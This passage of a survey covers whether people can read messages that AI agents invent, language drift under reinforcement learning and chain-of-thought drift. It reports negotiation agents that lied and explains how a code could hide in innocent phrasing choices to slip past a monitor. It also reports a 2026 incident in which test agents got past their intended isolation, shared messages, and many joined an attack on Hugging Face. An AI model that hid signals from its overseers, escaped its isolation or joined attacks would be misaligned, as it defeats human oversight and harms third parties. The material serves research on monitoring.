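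Lazaridou and colleagues' plot showed that similar-looking objects often got the same symbol, but the noise test later cast doubt on whether those symbols stood for concepts. In Lowe and colleagues' plot, the agent's internal values formed clear clusters by action even though its partner barely used the messages, because the network needed those clusters to choose its own actions. A plot with clear clusters can therefore accurately show how an agent sorts situations without being evidence of communication.

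*Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) plots the nine prototypes an agent used to report its position on a grid. Prototypes that were close together referred to nearby places, and the distance between two prototypes explained about half of the variation in the distance between their places. With one-hot symbols, it explained none. This is good evidence about the structure of the code. Testing whether a receiver uses that structure would require replacing a message with one from another cluster and checking whether the receiver heads for the corresponding place.

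### Trials with people

Few researchers have asked people to use agents' messages. Lazaridou and colleagues did so in an early test, after alternating the photograph game with training on 100 English labels. They showed people two images with the label for the sender's symbol and asked which image the label fitted better. They collected ten answers for each of 298 pairs, and 68% were correct, compared with 50% by chance.

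Most images in the test showed nothing named by the 100 labels, so people often had to make a loose association. All ten people chose a stretch of sea for "dolphin", and eight chose a patch of land for "fence". The result shows that people can partly follow how agents use taught words, but not that people can read an invented code. The researchers also included only pairs that the agent receiver had already got right, and a person and the receiver could choose the same image for different reasons.

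Karten and colleagues tested whether people could learn the agents' own symbols. In their first trial, a parent had to find a lost child on a grid within 20 steps, and the child sent one symbol to indicate its position. They recruited 106 people online and excluded 30 for unfinished sessions or failed attention checks. Each participant played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child, with an agent in the other role. Nobody explained the symbols, so participants had to learn them by playing.

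One group used the nine prototypes, shown on a map that placed similar ones near each other. The other used one-hot symbols, placed at random on a map with the same layout.

| | Prototypes | One-hot symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps, both roles | 12.74 | 13.64 |
| Average steps, person as the child | 13.09 | 14.54 |

The difference was clear only when people sent messages, not when they received them. If both roles count equally, people in the parent's role averaged about 12.4 and 12.7 steps. Karten and colleagues suggest that human parents kept exploring after an unhelpful message, whereas agents relied on it. People chose faster with practice, especially when sending prototypes, but there was no direct evidence that their teams performed better over time.

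They conclude that prototypes are interpretable to people, but the results support the narrower claim that people find it easier to choose from symbols arranged like the places they refer to. Someone monitoring a team would need to read its messages, and the trial doesn't show how much people gained by reading either kind because it had no group without messages.

Their second trial tested how often agents should communicate. After exclusions, 126 people each drove a car through a junction with five to nine agents, none of which could see the others. A program decoded the agents' messages and displayed warning triangles where other cars might be. People got through without a collision in 74.6% of rounds when agents communicated at every step, 80.1% when they communicated half the time, and 79.1% when they communicated 30% of the time. Fewer messages seem to have helped, but the participants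 never had to interpret the agents' symbols themselves.

In some later work, the agent learns the person's code instead. In *Learning Translations* (Cope and McBurney, 2024), agents first invent a code while practising a task. An agent then uses a record of the messages and actions of a team it will join to learn to translate between that code and the team's. Cope and McBurney report that an agent can learn to communicate with a person this way from manually collected data. This is useful for cooperation, but a message in the person's code does not necessarily explain why the agent acts as it does.

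Two newer trials involve language models rather than agents trained together by reward. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 15 people tried to pick one of ten flags from a model's description. They succeeded 85% of the time with ordinary descriptions of up to five words, 43% with single words from a code meant to be efficient, and 31% with a covert code of up to five words. Because the efficient code also used fewer words, only the ordinary and covert descriptions can be compared at roughly equal length. One of the models understood all three kinds better than people did.

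The 45 participants in *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) had more preparation. In sessions of about 70 minutes, they studied 15 invented words and then used them with another person or a language model. A similar lesson before Karten and colleagues' first trial would have helped separate the difficulty of learning a code from the difficulty of acting on it.

### How much a message can reveal

Even a perfect translation has a limit. A message of $k$ bits can take at most $2^k$ forms, so it can remove at most $k$ bits of an observer's uncertainty on average. Let $V$ be everything the observer already knows, and let $Z$ be anything still unknown, such as the sender's view, its memory or its policy. Over $T$ steps,

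$$I(Z; M_1, \dots, M_T \mid V) \le H(M_1, \dots, M_T \mid V) \le kT$$

A hunter that chooses one of six actions based on its own position, out of 49, and one of four symbols from its partner can face $49 \times 4 = 196$ situations, so there are $6^{196}$ possible rules for choosing an action. An observer who considered all the rules equally likely would need about 507 bits to identify the right one. A hunter that sent 2 bits per step would need at least 254 steps to describe its rule, even if it sent nothing else. In practice its messages are about prey, so they reveal much less about the rule. An observer who already knew that the hunter followed one of two rules would need only 1 bit.

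Longer messages can carry more information, but a reader may not see all of it. A GLC message has 32 bits, but in the blind hunt its translation is one of at most 1,362 sentences, which carries at most $\log_2 1362 \approx 10.4$ bits. More than 21 bits per step could therefore influence a teammate without appearing in the translation.

Understanding the message also isn't enough to predict what the receiver will do, because the receiver's policy depends on its private observation as well. In the three-bit game, a reader who knows agent 2's rule and decodes $s_1$ still has only an even chance of predicting agent 2's action without seeing $s_2$. Similarly, a readable program for choosing whom to contact doesn't show how an agent will use the reply.

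Karten and colleagues' trained cars, for example, sent the same symbol whether they were about to drive on or brake, so the symbol helped to locate a car but didn't show which it would do next. The researchers think the agents relied partly on their memory of earlier messages, which a person reading only the latest message would miss.

An observer can learn more about a policy by watching what agents do in different situations than by reading their messages. A choice among six actions can reveal up to $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits, while a symbol from a vocabulary of four can reveal at most 2. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains agents' behaviour by summarizing their policies and answering questions about them. In a study with 20 people, participants answered questions about how agents coordinated better with these summaries than with separate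 diagrams of each agent's behaviour.

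## Whether human words keep their meaning under reinforcement learning

*Language drift* is the loss of ordinary meaning or grammar when agents that use human words train on task reward. A message that passes every test of faithfulness today may fail after more training. The change is easy to miss because a person who knows English will keep reading "prey north" in the ordinary way, even if the agents now use it to mean something else.

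*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) describes the two stages in which such agents usually learn. First they learn to predict the next word in human text, which may be unrelated to the task. Drift happens in the second stage, when the agents talk to one another and training adjusts them to raise their score on the task.

### Why reward doesn't hold words in place

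Reward measures whether the team succeeded, so agents can use any wording their partners understand. Suppose hunters A and B both know English when they start training together. If A suddenly said "south" for north, B would go the wrong way, and the lost reward would push A back towards the usual meaning. Smaller changes aren't corrected this way, because B still finds the prey if A drops a word or says "north north". B then adjusts to A's habit, so A can move a little further from English. As in David Lewis's signalling game, many codes besides English would earn the same reward.

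Peters and colleagues use the linguistic distinction between *syntax* (how words form sentences), *semantics* (what the sentences literally mean) and *pragmatics* (what context adds). "North prey prey" has lost its syntax. If A says "prey south" when the prey is in the north, the syntax is intact but the semantics has changed. If the hunters treat a true report of "prey north" as an order to attack, the syntax and semantics are intact but the pragmatics has changed.

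### Charging for departures from human language

The usual protection is a penalty for departing from a language model. If $o$ is what the speaker observes, $m$ is its message and $R$ is the reward, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(o,m)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_o\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that writes the messages, $\pi_0$ is typically a frozen copy of it from before reward training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from that copy.

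The inputs to $\pi_0$ determine what the penalty protects. Suppose the prey is in the north and A always sends the same message $m$, so that the divergence is $-\ln \pi_0(m)$. A model that receives only text might assign equal probability to "prey north" and "prey south". A model that also receives the board as input might give the true sentence a probability of 0.95 and the false one 0.05.

| A's message | Divergence, model sees only text | Divergence, model also sees the board |
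|---|---|---|
| "Prey north" | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| "Prey south" | 0.69 | 3.00 |

The first model penalizes a true message and its opposite equally, so it can preserve grammar but not meaning. With the second model and $\beta = 0.1$, saying "prey south" is worthwhile for A only if it raises A's reward by more than about 0.29.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) describes a game in which agents translate a sentence into an intermediate language and then into a third. Adding a language model's score to the reward reduced drift somewhat, but the intermediate sentences still lost their meaning. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) started from an image-captioning model. Their divergence penalty limited both structural drift, in grammar and fluency, and semantic drift, in meaning.

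Even a model that sees everything leaves some freedom. If the partner doesn't change, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(m \mid o) \propto \pi_0(m \mid o)\, e^{R(o,m)/\beta}$$

Two phrasings that earn the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other. But if one earns 0.5 more reward and $\beta = 0.1$, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$, so it can overtake the other even if the other was originally 100 times as common.

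A speaker can also hide a code in its choice between ordinary phrasings. Suppose $\pi_0$ finds "prey in the north" and "prey to the north" equally likely, and A uses the first to mean "attack" and the second to mean "wait". The penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.07$. Every message is grammatical and true, and a person would have no reason to suspect that the preposition matters. The penalty also applies only to what A says, and B can start to treat an ordinary report as an order without any change in A's wording.

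### The negotiation agents of 2017

The best-known case of drift comes from agents that bargained in English. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had pairs of agents divide five to seven books, hats and balls. The full set was worth 10 points to each agent, but each had its own values for the items and couldn't see its partner's. Both got 0 if they failed to agree or reported different deals.

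The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One agent then practised against a copy of the imitator and learned from its own score. The copy stayed fixed because updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". After every four updates from reward, the learning agent was updated once on the human conversations.

Facebook's researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so when the agents began sending odd messages, they changed the experiment's settings and continued. Newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down robots that had invented a language. According to BOOM, a fact-checking site, one of the researchers, Dhruv Batra, complained that reporters had confused changing an experiment's parameters with shutting down an AI. Fortune (2026) gives an example of the odd messages, "i i can i i i everything else", which supposedly meant "I'll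 have three, and you have everything else". *Deal or No Deal?* doesn't test whether such messages had consistent meanings, and two networks that both change can produce repetitive text without having a language.

With the fixed partner and the human examples, the agents mostly wrote fluent English. *Perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word of a human message, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86 after reward training, or about 0.1 bits per word. Lewis and colleagues note that the change may reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse language.

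Some phrases did change their use. The strongest agents would open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which annoyed people. The messages were grammatical, but "deal" no longer committed the speaker to accepting an offer. In the human conversations, messages that opened this way often came at the end, and partners rarely replied with more bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to use these words because an offer that followed them was more likely to succeed.

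The agents sometimes lied by pretending to want an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later concede it. This works only if the listener takes "I want the book" in its ordinary sense. A method that stops language drift therefore won't stop deception, and may help a deceiver by keeping its words believable.

Lewis and colleagues also tried *rollouts*, in which an agent writes ten possible messages, simulates five continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the message with the highest expected score. Each cell below gives the agent's average score, then its partner's, counting failed negotiations as 0.

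| Agent | Against the imitator | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4; 5.5 | 4.7; 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1; 4.2 | 4.3; 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3; 5.1 | 5.2; 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3; 4.2 | 4.6; 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent that used both methods outscored its human partners on average, but it scored slightly lower against humans than the plain imitator did because so many people refused to agree to a deal. It tended to repeat the same demand in new words, which worked better on the imitator than on people. Training with a fixed partner can preserve an agent's English and still give it habits that suit only that partner.

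### Choosing among human sentences

Rollouts improved the score with people and left the network that writes the sentences unchanged. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman tested a similar idea in games where a speaker describes an image to a listener. A captioning model proposes several sentences, and a *reranker* picks one that is a likely caption and likely to be understood.

Suppose the captioning model gives "prey north" a probability of 0.5 and "prey north east" a probability of 0.4. Suppose also that B would find the prey 60% of the time after the first message and 95% of the time after the second. Multiplying the two probabilities for each message gives 0.30 and 0.38, so A sends "prey north east". A string like "north north prey" rarely appears among the proposals, however well B might respond to it.

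Speakers whose captioning model was trained directly on reward had by far the worst structural drift. Speakers trained on captions and the game together also drifted, but less. Two rerankers that left the captioning model unchanged had the best semantic scores and did well on the other measures. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman acknowledge that the semantic score partly favors the rerankers by design, because they choose among captions using the same kind of probability that the score measures.

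Rerankers can still learn a code hidden in prepositions if the listener learns along with them. Both "prey in the north" and "prey to the north" are good captions, so the speaker loses almost nothing by choosing one over the other. Selection with rollouts can also move an agent away from human habits. When Lewis and colleagues ranked 2,083 human messages by how well they suited each agent, the message a person had sent ranked 522nd on average for the imitator and 844th for the agent with rollouts.

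### Tying words to pictures and examples

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* rewards agents for fluent sentences and also constrains meaning by tying their words to images. Word counts show why the added constraint is needed. Agents trained on task reward alone used the vocabulary more evenly and repeated themselves. Agents that were also rewarded for fluency used common grammatical words even more than people do. Such filler can score well under a language model without informing the listener, but tying words to images gives the speaker an incentive to keep the words that describe the image.

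Human examples can also help words keep their meaning if they come with the situations they describe. The losses in LangGround and LAMARL pair each sentence with an observation, so they constrain meaning as well as grammar throughout reward training. The negotiation agents' supervised updates had a similar effect, because each human conversation came with the items and their values to the speaker.

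### Relearning the language from a teacher

*Seeded iterated learning* needs neither images nor extra rules about grammar. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, adapt the idea that codes change as each generation teaches the next:

1. Start with a *student* that has learned from human text.
2. Copy the student to make a *teacher*, and train the teacher on the task reward.
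3. Let the teacher produce messages, and train the student to imitate them.
4. Make a new teacher from the improved student, and repeat.

The student learns only from a sample of the teacher's messages, never directly from reward, so it is less likely to pick up rare or irregular habits. The method reduced drift and improved task performance compared with the baselines, both in a small version of David Lewis's game and in a translation game with natural language.

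But the method has no obvious defence against a regular change. If a teacher always says "south" for north, its messages are as easy to imitate as ordinary English, and the student will learn the swap. The protection depends on stopping each teacher's training before its language has changed much, and small regular changes could still add up over many generations.

### Private reasoning in language models

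People might want to monitor both the messages that large language models send to other agents and the private reasoning, or *chain of thought*, that many models write before they answer. A message has to make sense to another agent, so the wording depends partly on what that agent understands. The reasoning has to be usable only by the model that writes it.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study the private kind. The method in their title, reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), typically pays a model for a correct final answer and ignores the text that led to it. They define drift as

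$$LD(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is a question and $P$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would give. They prove that training on correct answers sets no upper limit on drift, while training on a fixed set of written examples does. The reason is simple. A reward for the answer is the same whatever the reasoning looks like, but a model that copies examples loses out if it stops assigning probability to them.

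A further theorem holds that any limit on drift also limits the best possible reward. Sullivan and Koller infer that keeping reasoning readable may have to cost performance. This doesn't follow, because their definition also counts the answers. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time, and a model writes exactly as they do except that it gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$. Its drift is

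$$0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{1-\epsilon} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{\epsilon}$$

This is 0.43 when $\epsilon$ is 1% and 2.26 when it is one in a million, and it grows without limit as $\epsilon$ approaches 0. By this definition, a model can drift arbitrarily far just by making fewer mistakes.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can account for the result. They reply that people's reasoning about very hard problems usually leads to wrong answers, so a model that wrote the same reasoning and then answered correctly must be using the words differently. But the model could instead write reasoning that people can follow but seldom produce, such as a correct proof that nobody had found. They give better evidence of a tradeoff when they cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made its reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance.

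They trained three small models on school mathematics, five times with RLVR and five times on written solutions. Other small models then read part of each chain of thought, without the question, and guessed which answer the trained model would give. In the last two columns, a negative number means that reasoning from RLVR was harder to follow than reasoning learned from written solutions.

| Model | Accuracy before | After RLVR | After examples | Read by three other models | Read by other runs of the same model |
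|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, though it often kept writing after its answer. Sullivan and Koller therefore think that models drift when reward makes them find new ways to reason, not when it only brings out existing abilities. This explanation is plausible, but three models and one dataset are too few to rule out other differences between the models as the cause. The reading test also favours reasoning that reveals its answer early, even if the rest is unclear.

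The last column, which is more relevant to communication, shows that Llama and Gemma models trained separately with RLVR understood one another less well than those trained on examples. This resembles what happens when pairs of agents invent codes separately, and it suggests that a second model with the same training may interpret the first poorly.

Models don't need reward training to use text that people can't read. Sullivan and Koller report that Zhu and colleagues (2026) used prompts alone to compress text into a form that is illegible to people but loses little for a language model. Researchers can also use training to help models communicate with people. Sullivan and Koller describe how Vaduguru and colleagues (2026) taught language models to settle on short conventions during a conversation, with the aim of making that communication efficient.

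### Exchanging vectors instead of text

Language models that work together can communicate without words. To write a word, a model reduces a long list of internal numbers to a choice from its vocabulary and discards the rest of the information. In a *latent* channel, the sender passes the numbers themselves to the receiving model as part of its input. A word from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 16.6 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can carry up to 65,536. The attraction is that the sender doesn't have to compress what it has computed into a sentence that the receiver must then interpret.

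Vectors are harder for a reader to interpret than drifted sentences because they contain no words whose use a person could study. LangGround matches each vector to the nearest sentence, but that sentence could leave out most of what influences the receiver. Swapping one vector for another can show that the channel matters, but not what the vector meant.

### A large record of agents' messages

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing found a place to leave messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The record of over 70,000 messages and files is an unusual test of whether people can read what agents write, because nobody had designed the agents' conventions for a human reader. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and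 collaboration* (2026) describes what outside researchers could learn from the record.

Most of the text consists of recognisable English words, squeezed together with names and abbreviations. The first message on the main board was

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

The sender clearly wants help, but a reader can understand "no consumer" only by knowing that the sender's task involved a bug whose output no other part of the program used. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. METR suggests that they shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. A human investigator has to reconstruct that context.

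The messages let METR follow how agents asked questions, assigned work and shared results. They also show conventions spreading, such as personal mailboxes and signatures that proved who had written a message. Simple text patterns sorted about 93% of all entries by type, but this is weak evidence of how well people understood them, because around seven in eight entries were fragments of files, which are easy to recognise. The investigators decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified and ran or inspected far fewer.

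At first, METR couldn't be sure from the messages alone whether each name on the board belonged to one agent, and in at least one case an agent accidentally posted under another's name. The investigators became more confident after receiving about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, which let them trace virtually any message to its author. The transcripts also contained the agents' private reasoning, which METR relied on to explain why agents had joined in. A monitor with access only to the board would have had much less evidence about the agents' motives.

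Some uncertainty remained even with both records. Agents had also communicated in other places, and most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. There was far too much text for people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Their analyses contained mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they described. Checking the analyses was difficult because both messages and reasoning were hard to interpret out of context.

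The board's odd style is not clear evidence of language drift, because agents had to write their messages as folder names, which would encourage short phrases joined by underscores even without drift. To find out whether reward training had changed the agents' language, researchers would need to give an earlier version of the model the same channel and tasks, then compare how the two versions used the same words.
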